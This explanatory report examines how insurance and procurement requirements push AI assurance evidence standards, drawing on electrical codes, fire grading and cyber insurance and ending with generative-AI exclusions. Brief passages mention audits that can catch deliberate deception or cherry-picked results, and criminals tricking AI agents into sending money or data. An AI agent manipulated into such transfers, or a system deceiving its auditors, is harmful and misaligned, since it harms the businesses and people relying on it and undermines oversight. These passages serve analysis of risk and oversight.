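# How insurance and procurement requirements shape AI assurance and evidence standards

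## How insurers and buyers come to set evidence standards

AI assurance is the work of gathering and checking evidence that an AI system does what its supplier claims. Laws require some of this work, but a good deal of it happens because insurers and buyers will not go ahead without it. An insurer might refuse to cover a company's chatbot, or a government department might refuse to buy one, until the supplier provides the evidence they ask for.

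Insurers and large buyers influenced safety practice in this way long before AI, in fields such as shipping, fire protection and electrical goods. The arrangements differ mainly in who bears the loss when something fails, what evidence that party demands, who checks the evidence, and what happens when the product changes after the check.

### From a private demand to a general standard

The process usually starts with the insurer, which must hold reserves against future claims. When it cannot judge a new risk, it narrows the cover, raises the price or attaches conditions. According to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, companies accept such conditions because few of them can operate uninsured, and the conditions then become ordinary practice in the industry. Business customers spread these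 conditions further because they routinely turn away suppliers that cannot prove they have insurance. Insurance requirements can create very large leverage. In 2012, the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off the liability insurance that nearly all major oil ports require.

Public authorities often get involved after private bodies have written a standard. In the United States, private bodies draft the model fire and building codes. The main one is the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), which fire insurance underwriters founded in 1896. A model code has no legal force until a state or local government adopts it. Most do, and CSIS attributes this to insurers, who grade how strictly each community enforces its code and set premiums accordingly.

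Courts use private standards less directly. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) expect that certification, meaning an assessor's formal statement that a system meets a published standard, will almost never decide a US negligence case by itself. (The lead author works for a company that insures AI agents and maintains a certification standard for them, a conflict of interest the report discloses.) Courts instead rely on the Hand formula, under which a defendant is negligent if the burden of a further precaution was smaller than the probability of the harm times its size (B < P × L). A widely used standard still helps judges and juries see which precautions a reasonable company would have considered, and a defendant can show them the paperwork from an audit.

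CSIS itself raises the objection that insurers are unelected and need not consider the public interest, only their own loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims). It responds that legislation on fast-moving technology tends to arrive late or not at all. That may well be right, but it doesn't address insurers' lack of public accountability. The response also assumes that insurers will stay in the market and set conditions, whereas many have so far responded to AI by excluding it from coverage.

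### Why an insurer needs more than a customer's word

Underwriting is an insurer's decision whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price. Poor information can undermine that decision through adverse selection, in which the riskiest customers tend to be the most eager to buy cover and the insurer cannot tell them from safer ones. Suppose two companies use AI agents, systems that plan and take actions with little or no human supervision, to handle refunds. One has good safeguards and can expect losses of $10,000 a year, while the other can expect $90,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them charges each $50,000. Only the careless company buys the cover, so the insurer collects $50,000 against $90,000 of expected claims.

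Moral hazard arises after the sale, when a customer may take less care because its losses are insured. Suppose the careless company could cut its expected losses by $40,000 by paying someone $25,000 to review large refunds. Without insurance, it would save $15,000 overall. With full cover at a fixed price, the company would pay for the reviewer but the insurer would keep the $40,000 saving, so the company would probably drop the reviewer. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer pays, restores some of the incentive to keep the reviewer. A discount for having a reviewer does too, provided the insurer can verify that there is one.

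Accumulation risk is the chance that one cause produces losses for many policyholders at once. Take 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of losing $100,000. If the losses are independent, the insurer expects about ten claims a year, or $1 million, and will rarely see more than twenty. If every loss would instead come from a defect in one foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model on which many products are built), the yearly average is still $1 million, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 million in about one year in 100. Many customers could share a model, since Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for over 80 per cent of the enterprise market for such models. Inspecting each customer's safeguards does little about a weakness in a shared model, so the insurer has to find out which model each customer uses.

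Good evidence can help insurers tell safer customers from riskier ones, and can also change how customers behave. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a US study of car insurance in which safer drivers tended to volunteer for monitoring in exchange for a possible discount, and then became 30 per cent safer still. It also describes cases where insurance worked less well, in which insurers underpriced risk to win market share, or coached employers more on avoiding lawsuits than on treating staff properly. Trout finds that insurers make much more effort with large commercial clients than with consumers and small businesses, and that clear, strict liability helps because prevention then saves more money than legal manoeuvring.

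### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

**Supplier documents** are the cheapest evidence. A policy, a technical description or a self-attestation (the supplier's own unchecked statement that it meets a requirement) records what the supplier says it does and gives the insurer or buyer something to hold it to. These documents do not show whether the supplier does what they describe.

The insurer or buyer chooses the questions in a **questionnaire**, but the supplier still answers them. This makes answers comparable across applicants, and a false answer may give an insurer grounds to dispute a claim. Trout and colleagues note that policyholders often answer incorrectly, some through misunderstanding and some deliberately, and that an annual form describes only one point in time. Yes-or-no questions also miss differences in quality. A company with an excellent filter and a company with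 a useless one would both answer yes to "Do you filter the system's outputs?"

**Test results** show how a system behaves. Performance evaluations measure how often it fails under the conditions expected in use, which an insurer can use to estimate the frequency of losses. Red teams deliberately try to make the system fail to find out how serious its failures can be, which helps the insurer estimate the severity of losses. But even if an agent handles 1,000 simulated requests without an error, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million requests. That estimate also assumes the simulated requests resemble real ones. A supplier that runs its own tests can also choose to publish only the favourable results.

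In an **independent audit**, a third-party assessor, independent of supplier and buyer, checks the tests, the documents and sometimes the whole company. How much this adds depends on the assessor's time and access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) describe four levels of audit in *Frontier AI Auditing*. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks with limited access and accept most of the company's statements without checking them. They can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests reveal, but not gaps between the paperwork and what staff do. At the next level, they work for months, interview staff, repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirm that the model they examined is the one in use, which can expose cherry-picked results. Only the top two levels can reliably detect deliberate deception, and Brundage and colleagues judged those levels not yet feasible in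 January 2026.

A prototype in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) gives a stage of a system's life the lowest of four ratings if auditors lack the access to rate even one of its subcategories, and the system overall then gets the lowest rating too. A more lenient rule would let a supplier get a better rating by hiding a weakness than by disclosing it.

Audits also vary in quality, so a careful test may well be better evidence than a cursory audit. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance, and Trout and colleagues write that few if any are certified by the national accreditation service.

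**Continuing monitoring** can detect changes that occur after an audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or the users' behaviour changes. Records from the live system can show which model version is running, whether someone has switched off a filter, and what actions an agent takes. But they cover only what somebody chose to log, and they reveal little about management or about rare failures that have not happened yet. Brundage and colleagues therefore want automated monitoring alongside periodic deep reviews, with a fresh review after a major release or a serious incident.

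### What insurers and buyers can do with the evidence

An insurer can refuse cover, vary the price, or require certain safeguards as a condition of cover. It may monitor the customer during the policy. After a loss, it can investigate and refuse to pay if the policyholder broke the terms. The threat of a denied claim gives policyholders a strong reason to follow those terms. But denying a claim doesn't help someone the AI system has already harmed, and may leave them suing a company that cannot pay.

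A buyer's influence begins with the rules on who may bid. Contract terms can then require the supplier to report incidents or give notice before it replaces the underlying model, and can reserve the buyer's right to test the system. The buyer can back these terms by threatening to terminate the contract, but this becomes harder once its own work depends on the product. Buyers can also rely on insurers' judgement by requiring suppliers to carry insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments do this when they buy from leading AI developers, and that they also include audit requirements in procurement.

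### Underwriters Laboratories and the electrical codes

Proponents of AI insurance most readily cite the example of electricity. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* begins with William Henry Merrill, a young engineer who inspected new and unproven electrical installations at the 1893 World's Columbian Exposition in Chicago. He then opened a one-room laboratory above a fire insurance patrol station, with $350 of equipment. *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*, a company history, names the Chicago Board of Fire Underwriters and the Western Insurance Association as his laboratory's backers. According to Brady's *129 Years*, Merrill signed his first test report on 24 March 1894. The common statement that property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) is therefore fair about the funding, but it slightly understates Merrill's role. According to Scientific American's *Safety Science Expands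 to Meet Global Threats*, equipment manufacturers also helped pay for the early experiments. The companies being tested therefore helped fund the tester from the start, an arrangement that still worries people who design audits.

Property insurers paid for the damage from electrical fires, and the UL mark on a product saved them from testing it themselves. Retailers and wholesale buyers began looking for the mark too. No general law required it, but the National Electrical Code, which the NFPA drafts, came to require that certain products be listed by an approved independent body such as UL. By then, those products could not be legally installed without the proof that fire insurers had wanted, and UL no longer depended on insurers for funding.

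The arc-fault circuit interrupter, a later device that cuts the power when it detects dangerous sparking in the wiring, gives an idea of the pace. Trout and colleagues recount that UL investigated the technology in 1995 and issued a standard in late 1996, and that the Code required the devices in 1999. Four years is quick for a building code but would be far too slow for AI agents, whose capabilities shift within months. Trout and colleagues concede that the analogy is weakest here.

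### Scoring a town's fire protection

Insurers also grade places on fire protection. The Insurance Services Office, which supplies ratings and standard policy forms to US insurers, uses a Fire Suppression Rating Schedule that descends from a 1915 grading schedule. According to Elsie Fire's *Classification Rating*, a local fire district's guide for residents, the fire department accounts for 50 points, the water supply for 40 and emergency communications for 10. A newer category for fire prevention, public education and fire investigation is worth another 5.5, bringing the maximum to 105.5.

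ISO Mitigation's *Items Considered in the FSRS* describes a deduction called "divergence", which lowers a town's total if its fire department score or its water score lags behind the other, because even an excellent fire department can do only so much without water. A town with 45 of 50 points for its firefighters and 10 of 40 for its water loses the 35 points it failed to earn, plus this deduction.

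The score determines a class from 1 (best) to 10, which insurers use in underwriting and to calculate premiums. North Carolina's fire marshal's office (NC OSFM) tells communities that, other things being equal, property insurance costs less in a well-rated place. The town pays for the hydrants, but the savings go to property owners. When the NFPA or the waterworks and emergency-communications associations update their standards, ISO Mitigation changes its evaluation to match.

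A companion schedule uses over 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. Trout and colleagues argue that insurers give discounts because the schedules work, and cite an estimate that adopting up-to-date building codes returns $11 for every $1 spent. That estimate covers the codes and does not isolate the effect of grading. Trout and colleagues want a similar composite score for AI agents, covering safeguards, monitoring, stress tests and governance. The divergence rule seems worth copying, since good monitoring is of little use if nobody at the company has the authority to act on an alert.

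### How much did the standards reduce electrical fires?

Trout and colleagues write that UL's standards save lives. As evidence, they cite a fall in US residential fires involving electrical failure, from over 63,000 in 1996, the year of the arc-fault standard, to about 46,000 in 2019. That is a drop of about 27 per cent, but it is difficult to attribute to the standard.

The decline was already under way in the early 1980s. NFPA's *Home Electrical Fires* (2019) gives 75,000 fires in 1980 and 66,500 in 1982, a fall half as large as that of the 23 years after 1996. Home fires of every kind were also becoming rarer. NFPA's *Home Structure Fires* reports that they fell by 51 per cent between 1980 and 2017, from 734,000 to 357,000. Electrical fires fell by roughly 39 per cent between 1980 and 2019. If electrical standards had been the main cause, one would expect electrical fires to have fallen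 faster than home fires overall, but they fell more slowly.

The way fires were counted also changed when a new version of the national fire reporting system came in between 1999 and 2001. *Home Electrical Distribution or Lighting Fires* (Hall, 2008) found that estimates for fires from wiring, lighting and similar equipment then settled at about half their late-1990s level, a much larger fall than the earlier trend suggested. Hall's category is not identical to "electrical failure", so the size of the distortion may differ, but any comparison of 1996 with 2019 spans the change in reporting systems. More recent figures avoid this problem and are discouraging. *Residential Building Fire Causes (2014-2023)*, from the U.S. Fire Administration, shows that electrical malfunction fires rose by 2 per cent over the decade while heating fires fell by 31 per cent.

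The national totals may understate the standards' effect. Americans have more homes and more electrical devices than in 1980, so the risk per device has fallen by more than the raw count. Code changes mostly affect new wiring, so older houses dilute their effect for decades. Engineers at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that arc-fault interrupters could prevent half or more of electrical fires, though this is a judgement of the device's potential rather than a count of fires prevented. UL had also been testing products for 86 years when the NFPA series begins, and may have made its largest contribution in those earlier decades. A proper test would compare similar homes with and without the devices, or places that adopted the same code in different years, which national totals don't allow. The standards probably account for some of the 17,000 fewer fires a year, though possibly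 only a small share.

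## Cyber insurance as the nearest precedent

Electrical wiring changes slowly, so fire insurers had decades to learn what made it safe. Cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking, data theft and computer failures, have a harder job because their customers' software and the attackers' methods can both change within a policy year. AI agents present much the same difficulty, so cyber insurance is probably the best available guide to how insurers will handle them.

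Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that cyber insurance covers only 28 per cent of the losses in an average breach, leaving insured companies to bear the rest. Insurers pass about half of their premiums, and the accompanying risk, to reinsurers (companies that insure insurers). The top five reinsurers hold about 62 per cent of the cyber reinsurance market, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. These few companies could therefore change what evidence insurers across the market demand.

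### From silent cover to stand-alone policies

Insurers took on some of their cyber risk without meaning to. Suppose malware wipes the computers that run a factory, and the factory's property policy covers "physical loss or damage" without mentioning malware. Whether the policy pays depends on how a court reads those words. Cover for a risk that a policy neither names nor excludes is called silent cover. The insurer charged nothing for the risk and asked nothing about the factory's security. It would also record any claim as a property claim, so nobody could easily work out how many of its policies a single piece of malware might affect. Trout and colleagues write that ambiguous terms led to years of litigation, largely over property and other neighbouring kinds of insurance.

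Insurers responded with exclusions, which are policy terms that remove a kind of loss from cover, and they are now doing the same for AI. Underwriters then knew which policies no longer carried the risk, but they learned nothing about the customers. An insurer that excludes hacking has little reason to ask about passwords, and it doesn't pay the hacking claims it could learn from.

Stand-alone policies offered affirmative cover, which names the risk and sets terms for it. Insurers could charge a separate premium for hacking and count the claims against it. In 2024, policies covering only cyber risk brought in 96 per cent of US cyber premiums, according to NAIC, although there were more endorsements (additions to a standard policy that change what it covers). Insurers still excluded some losses, such as those from warlike attacks and failures of critical infrastructure, to limit accumulation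 risk, the risk that one event leads to many claims at once. Underwriters could learn from the claims how often their customers as a group suffered losses, but not which applicant was likely to suffer the next one.

### Questionnaires, required controls and outside scans

Security questionnaires gave underwriters their first information about individual applicants. An insurer could ask how a company backed up its data or who could install software, and use the answers to sort applicants by risk before any of them had a loss. However, it still had to rely on applicants to answer accurately.

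Insurers then began to require certain answers. The best-known requirement is multi-factor authentication (MFA), where users log in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Once an insurer requires MFA, an underwriter can assume that a customer either has it or has made a false statement. This assurance is more legal than technical, because nobody has yet checked the customer's systems.

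Trout and colleagues argue that when insurers compete hard for customers, they lose the leverage to insist on good security, because applicants who dislike the conditions can go elsewhere. They think pressure from reinsurers and oversight bodies could have spread MFA much earlier and reduced the 2020 and 2021 surge in ransomware (attacks in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment). This is plausible but speculative.

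Cyber insurers also offer discounts of up to 25 per cent for excellent security, including MFA, reliable backups and software that detects intruders. On a $40,000 premium, that is worth at most $10,000 a year, so a company would need other reasons to spend $30,000 on new security. A requirement puts more pressure on the company because it could lose its cover altogether. Discounts also go to companies that already had good security, so high take-up doesn't show that the discount changed anyone's behaviour.

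Outside scanning gave underwriters evidence that did not come from the applicant. Software examines the internet-facing parts of a company's network and can assess the company's security in minutes. Insurers can repeat the scan throughout the policy and alert customers to new weaknesses, which keeps up with changes far better than an annual form. But the scan cannot show whether staff need a second proof of identity to reach an internal server, or whether the backups work. Some insurers have therefore arranged to get security data from the cloud companies that host their customers' systems. These checks fall well short of the audits that some US government buyers require, but they are cheap enough for small policies. Large companies with complicated risks still go through a more manual process.

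### Travelers against International Control Services

A dispute from 2022 shows how an answer on an application can decide whether an insurer pays. That April, Travelers issued a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. According to JD Supra's (2022) description of Travelers' complaint, ICS's chief executive had to sign a "Multi-Factor Authentication Attestation" as part of the application. Ransomware hit ICS in May, apparently for the second time in two years, according to the law firm Reed Smith (2022). Travelers says it then found that ICS used multi-factor authentication (MFA) only to protect its firewall, the barrier between its network and the internet. The law firm Browne Jacobson reports that the server and other systems lacked MFA.

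On 6 July, Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the $1 million policy. Rescission goes further than refusing a claim, because it treats the contract as if it had never existed. Travelers said it would not have issued the policy had it known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). This argument concerns the decision to sell the policy, so it does not depend on whether the attackers got in because the protection was missing.

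ICS gave up within two months. On 26 August, both sides asked the court to declare the policy void "from its inception" and agreed that nobody could claim under it for past, present or future losses (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court therefore never had to decide whether the attestation was false.

The attestation cost Travelers almost nothing. It probably deterred some honest companies that lacked MFA, and it let Travelers avoid paying a company that had signed anyway. Travelers found the problem only after the attack, when it faced a payout of up to $1 million. By then, ICS had to bear the loss itself, and anyone with a claim against ICS could no longer be paid from the policy.

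The threat of losing cover can improve security only if customers understand what they are signing. An executive might honestly believe that a company "uses MFA" because its firewall does, and the threat would not correct that mistake. An outside scan could well have missed the problem too, because the protected firewall was the part facing the internet.

It is hard to tell how often insurers refuse to pay for this reason. NAIC reports that US insurers closed 28,555 cyber claims without payment in 2024 and 9,941 with payment, but does not give the reasons. Over a third of the unpaid claims were made under excess policies, which pay only after another policy has reached its limit. Other losses may have been smaller than the deductible.

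### What the loss ratios show

Trout and colleagues argue that insurers' efforts do reduce losses, and their main evidence is the gap between the best and worst cyber insurers. Among the 20 largest US groups in 2024, the five with the lowest loss ratios averaged 24 per cent and the five with the highest averaged 85 per cent, against 52 per cent for all 20. NAIC's table for that year gives the same averages.

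Trout and colleagues write that the top quarter's loss ratios are consistently more than 20 per cent lower than the market's, and "29% on average over the last 8 years". Their chart covers only seven years, from 2018 to 2024. It is also unclear whether 29 per cent is the size of the gap or the loss ratio itself.

The larger problem is that they sorted the insurers by the result they wanted to explain. If 20 equally careful insurers had different luck, the luckiest five would still look much better than the unluckiest five. Luck can matter a great deal, because one extra $10 million claim adds more than five points to the loss ratio of an insurer with $180 million in premiums.

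If skill explained most of the gap, the same insurers should do well year after year, but some insurers' results have changed a lot. AXA's loss ratio fell from 98.2 per cent in 2020 (NAIC, 2021) to 36 per cent in 2024, the fourth lowest of the 20. AIG's loss ratio for stand-alone policies fell from 131.8 to 47.8 per cent in a single year (Carrier Management, 2023). Both companies may have become much better at underwriting, but higher prices or good luck could also explain changes this large.

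Trout and colleagues point to Beazley and to Corvus, now part of Travelers, as insurers that combine cover with extensive help on security. Beazley had the lowest loss ratio in 2024, at 9 per cent. The ratio for the whole Travelers group, not just Corvus, was 54 per cent, slightly worse than average.

They also note that the gap in loss ratios between the best and worst quarters of insurers widened from 53 points in 2019 to 74 in 2020, as ransomware surged, and take this as a sign that careful underwriting paid off. But a general rise in claims would widen the gap anyway. If claims rise by half for two insurers with loss ratios of 20 and 60 per cent, the ratios become 30 and 90, and the gap grows from 40 points to 60 without any change in the insurers' relative skill.

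Loss ratios also depend on price. In 2022, the US loss ratio for stand-alone policies fell from 68 to 43 per cent, according to the rating agency Fitch in Carrier Management. Premiums per stand-alone policy rose by 45 per cent that year and claims became 12 per cent less frequent, according to the broker Aon in ProgramBusiness' *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022* (2023). If claims per policy had cost the same, the price rise alone would have cut the ratio to about 47 per cent (68 ÷ 1.45). Including the drop in claim frequency brings it to about 41 per cent (68 × 0.88 ÷ 1.45), close to the actual figure. Higher prices therefore explain most of the improvement.

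The drop in claim frequency might be due to insurers' security demands. Fitch noted that insurers had become stricter about security while raising prices substantially (Insurance Journal, 2024). But insurers may simply have turned away applicants with weaker security, or criminals may have been less active that year.

The 2023 figures are more encouraging. Claims for customers' own losses rose 50 per cent, partly because of ransomware, and premiums hardly changed, yet the overall loss ratio fell to 41.6 per cent, according to Risk & Insurance's *U.S. Cyber Insurance Market Slows, Adapts in 2023*. The average claim must have shrunk, at least on the figures then available, and the article partly credits customers' improved security.

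However, early figures can be too low. *Cyber Market Report 2024* (2024), from the insurer Tokio Marine HCC, warns that losses recognised after year-end can add 50 per cent or more to the initial total. That would raise the 35.5 per cent reported for cyber cover sold as part of a wider package to more than 53 per cent.

By 2025, the US loss ratio was back up to 53 per cent after a long run of price cuts, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026). Customers' security probably didn't deteriorate that much in two years, so the loss ratio is a poor measure of it, though a reasonable measure of whether insurers charge enough.

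### Choosing safer customers and making customers safer

An insurer's claims per customer can fall even if the number of successful attacks doesn't. Suppose 100 companies apply for cover. Half have multi-factor authentication (MFA) and a 2 per cent chance of a breach each year, while the other half lack it and have a 6 per cent chance. Together they can expect four breaches a year. If the insurer turns away the 50 companies without MFA, its expected claim rate falls from 4 to 2 per cent, but the 100 companies can still expect four breaches a year.

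Now suppose that 30 of the rejected companies install MFA to get cover, and that this cuts their risk to 2 per cent. The expected number of breaches falls to 2.8. The insurer's claim rate is 2 per cent in both cases, so it cannot tell from its own records whether it has reduced harm or only selected safer customers. To find out, someone would also have to track the companies it rejected.

Trout and colleagues cite what they call a survey of German businesses, which seems to offer such a comparison. Cyber losses to insured companies grew by about 70 per cent over four years, while losses across the economy grew by 250 per cent. Their source, Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* (2025), attributes the comparison to "insurance industry figures", and the only footnote it gives for the comparison leads to charts from Bitkom, a German digital industry association.

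Those charts, Bitkom's *Wirtschaftsschutz 2024* (2024), come from a telephone survey of 1,003 companies with at least ten employees. They do not separate insured companies from uninsured ones or show a 250 per cent rise. Total damage, which includes counterfeit products and physical theft, rose by 32 per cent between 2022 and 2024, from €202.7 billion to €266.6 billion. The 70 and 250 per cent figures may come from other data, but readers cannot check them from the published material.

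The comparison would be weak even if both figures were right. Allianz Commercial itself observes that companies that buy cyber insurance tend to be more aware of risk and more willing to spend on security, so they might have fared better than other companies even without insurance. It also quotes a World Economic Forum finding that only 7 per cent of highly resilient organisations said they had no cyber insurance. That could mean insurance makes companies resilient, or that resilient companies find it easier to get insured.

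Criminals can also switch targets. Allianz Commercial's head of cyber claims says that attackers who find large companies harder to penetrate are "moving down the chain", and that the firms Allianz sends to deal with attacks are busy mostly with uninsured and smaller companies. If so, some of the losses that insured companies avoid fall on others instead, and the gap between insured and uninsured companies would exaggerate the benefit to society.

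There is even less evidence about particular controls. Allianz Commercial says that in more than 80 per cent of its claims above €1 million, the customer's own decisions contributed significantly to the size of the loss, and that basic measures such as MFA and backups could have prevented or contained most incidents. This is an insurer's judgement after the event, and it does not show how often companies with the same weaknesses made no claim.

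Allianz Commercial also says that good detection and response can cut the cost of a claim by a factor of 1,000. The figure matches its worked example of a manufacturer with 2,000 employees, which loses €20,000 if it catches an attack early and €20 million if it does not. The example shows why speed matters but does not measure the average effect of detection software.

Insurers could get a much better estimate of what a requirement achieves from data they already hold. Suppose an insurer requires MFA for every policy that renews from 1 January. Companies that renew in January must comply at once, while similar companies that renewed in December have almost a year before the rule applies to them. The insurer could compare attacks on the two groups during that time, and keep counting attacks on companies that left because of the rule.

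### The sceptics' case

In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that liability or insurance can do much to make AI safe, using cybersecurity as their main precedent. They published the paper shortly after California passed a law requiring large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. An earlier bill, which was vetoed, had focused instead on making these companies liable for harm.

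The median annual loss from a cybersecurity breach rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over 15 years, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry research body. Losses might have risen even faster without insurance, but the trend alone cannot show this, so supporters of cyber insurance have to rely on comparisons like the German one.

Sceptics point partly to competition between insurers, which treated their claims data as a commercial advantage and were slow to share it. Each insurer therefore had to work out from its own limited records which controls helped. Major US insurers did not set up CyberAcuView, a company to pool their data, until 2021.

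Insurance can also encourage crime. A gang that expects an insurer to pay the ransom has more reason to attack and to demand a large sum. Trout and colleagues accept that scholars generally doubt that cyber insurers improve security, partly for this reason. The same problem arises with AI when criminals trick an agent into sending them money or data. It matters much less when a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund policy, because nobody plans that error with the insurance in mind.

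After a breach, the policyholder calls the insurer's 24-hour hotline. The insurer brings in a lawyer, known as a breach coach, from an approved list, and the lawyer calls in technical investigators. Trout and colleagues report evidence from cyber insurance that companies bury forensic findings instead of sharing them, because a written account of what went wrong could help someone sue them for negligence.

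This cuts insurers off from some of their most useful information. Suppose investigators find that the attackers got in through a forgotten server that no questionnaire had asked about. If they tell only the lawyer, and only by phone, the insurer cannot add the question to next year's form, and its other customers stay exposed. The insurer's underwriters would like a full report, but if the policy covers lawsuits, the insurer also pays the damages that the report might help someone win.

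Trout and colleagues expect AI insurers to share data more easily than cyber insurers, because a chatbot's error rate neither helps attackers nor reveals personal information. Lawyers would still worry about lawsuits, since a record showing that a company knew its chatbot gave wrong answers 2 per cent of the time would be very useful to a customer suing over a wrong answer.

One proposal is for insurers to encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim, and for governments to change the rules on what evidence the other side can demand in court. The two measures probably need to go together, because if insurers required reports that opponents could still obtain, companies would have a strong incentive to keep them vague.

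## Liability insurers' exclusions for AI

Many US liability insurers have responded to AI by seeking permission to exclude it from their policies. Excluding AI means they don't have to work out which questions to ask customers about it, a process that took cyber insurers years for cyber risk. The policy most affected is commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which businesses of all kinds buy to pay for injuries and property damage they cause to others. Until recently these policies did not mention AI, so any cover for it was implicit, or "silent".

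### What the exclusions remove

Most commercial general liability (CGL) insurers build their policies on forms from Verisk's Insurance Services Office (ISO) (Lyons, 2026, *Arising Out of AI?*). Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers three optional endorsements that exclude losses "arising out of" generative AI. The table is based on Verisk's descriptions of these endorsements, as reported by Insurance Journal.

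| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Losses it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | CGL | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | CGL | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Separate cover for products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" means wrongs such as libel or copying someone's work in an advertisement. According to Big I's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, all three forms define generative AI as a machine-based learning system or model, trained on data, that can create "content or responses", including text, images and code. "Responses" is loose enough that an insurer might argue the definition covers software few people would call generative.

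W.R. Berkley, a US insurer, has written a much broader exclusion. It removes coverage for claims connected with "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development" of AI, so an allegation that AI was involved may be enough to trigger it. According to Policyholder Pulse's *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies*, Berkley's definition of AI includes any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Read literally, that definition would include a spam filter. Berkley uses this wording in policies that cover directors, professional mistakes and the management of benefit plans, but not in commercial general liability (CGL) policies.

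### One claim under four wordings

Suppose a contractor building a deck for a restaurant asks a chatbot how thick the beams should be. A month after he finishes, the deck collapses and injures a diner, who sues him for $400,000.

Under CG 40 47, an insurer can refuse to pay if the injury arose out of a chatbot's answer, and it may not matter that a contractor did everything else himself. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a researcher at the insurance marketplace Trades Coverage, who warns that a single estimate or design decision could bring a claim within the exclusion.

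Under CG 40 48, the insurer would still have to pay, because a broken leg is not an advertising injury. CG 35 08 matters only if the contractor bought separate cover for completed work. In that case the insurer could refuse to pay, because he had already finished the deck.

Berkley's wording would not affect the diner's claim on the CGL policy. But the restaurant might also sue the contractor over his faulty design, and he might have a professional liability policy with Berkley's exclusion. The insurer could then cite the exclusion if the restaurant alleged that he used AI, even if he had worked out the beams by hand. The insurer could also cite it if he had used an older program that recommends beam sizes but generates no text.

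The insurer might not win. Courts generally read exclusions narrowly, according to Policyholder Pulse, a legal blog written for policyholders. If the diner also alleges that the contractor used too few bolts, that claim might be covered, because the deck might have collapsed whatever the chatbot said. An insurer usually has to defend the whole lawsuit if any part of it might be covered. Courts may also reject a reading so broad that it removes most of the cover the customer paid for.

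CSIS objects that under Berkley's wording, a plaintiff's lawyer can remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. The criticism of the drafting is fair, but most plaintiffs want the insurer's money, so they have good reason to leave AI out of the complaint. Cover may therefore depend on how a lawyer describes the accident, which Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* calls "classification risk".

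If the insurer refuses to pay, the contractor has little chance of passing the loss to the chatbot's supplier. CSIS points out that OpenAI's standard business terms cap its liability at what the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A contractor who had paid $300 could recover at most $300 and would owe the other $399,700 himself. The diner would not recover any part he could not pay.

### Permission to exclude and exclusions in force

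US insurers generally file new policy wording with each state's insurance regulator. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions. CSIS also cites a report by the news site The Information that regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests by April 2026. The approval rate is based on requests from insurers' subsidiaries, so one large group can be counted many times.

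Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. A year earlier there were none. The number of filing records doesn't measure how many policies carry the exclusion. If 60 groups each filed once in all 50 states, they would create 3,000 records before selling a single policy with it. The title of Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, is therefore misleading, since it is based on the 2,369 filing records.

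Insurers with permission to exclude AI don't have to do so. AIG has secured the right to exclude it but says it has no current plans to do so. Joe Lam, a Verisk vice president who helped write the ISO endorsements, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. According to Big I, a co-founder of Testudo predicted that 95 per cent of insurers would use them immediately, but Testudo sells cover for the risks they exclude.

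One estimate suggests that the exclusions had removed little cover by mid-2026. CSIS reports that AIUC, which insures AI agents, estimated in July that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to such agents was in silent cover. AIUC also has a commercial interest, and its figure applies to agents rather than all generative AI.

As further evidence of a retreat, CSIS reproduces a chart that matches 14 AI risks with eight types of policy and labels about 80 per cent of the combinations "excluded". The Geneva Association adapted the chart from one that the broker Aon published in 2023, before ISO wrote its endorsements. Many of the gaps also reflect the normal division of coverage between policies. For example, employment insurance isn't meant to cover patent infringement.

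More exclusions may well follow. Verisk confirmed in July that it was considering exclusions for AI agents, so insurers could file a second set of forms before anyone knows how widely they use the first.

### Why insurers find generative AI hard to cover

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner set out in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025) applied them to generative AI. The table summarises its reasoning and shows in bold the three criteria that generative AI fails.

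| Criterion | What insurers need | Difficulty with generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses that occur by chance | Without systematic testing, nobody can tell whether failures are random |
| **Maximum possible loss** | A worst case the insurer can afford | One fault can cause widespread disruption |
| **Average loss amount** | A moderate typical loss | Fines and reputational damage can make single incidents very costly |
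| Loss frequency | Enough losses to estimate a rate | Little history so far, though this should improve |
| **Information asymmetry** | Roughly the same knowledge as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify systems and safeguards |
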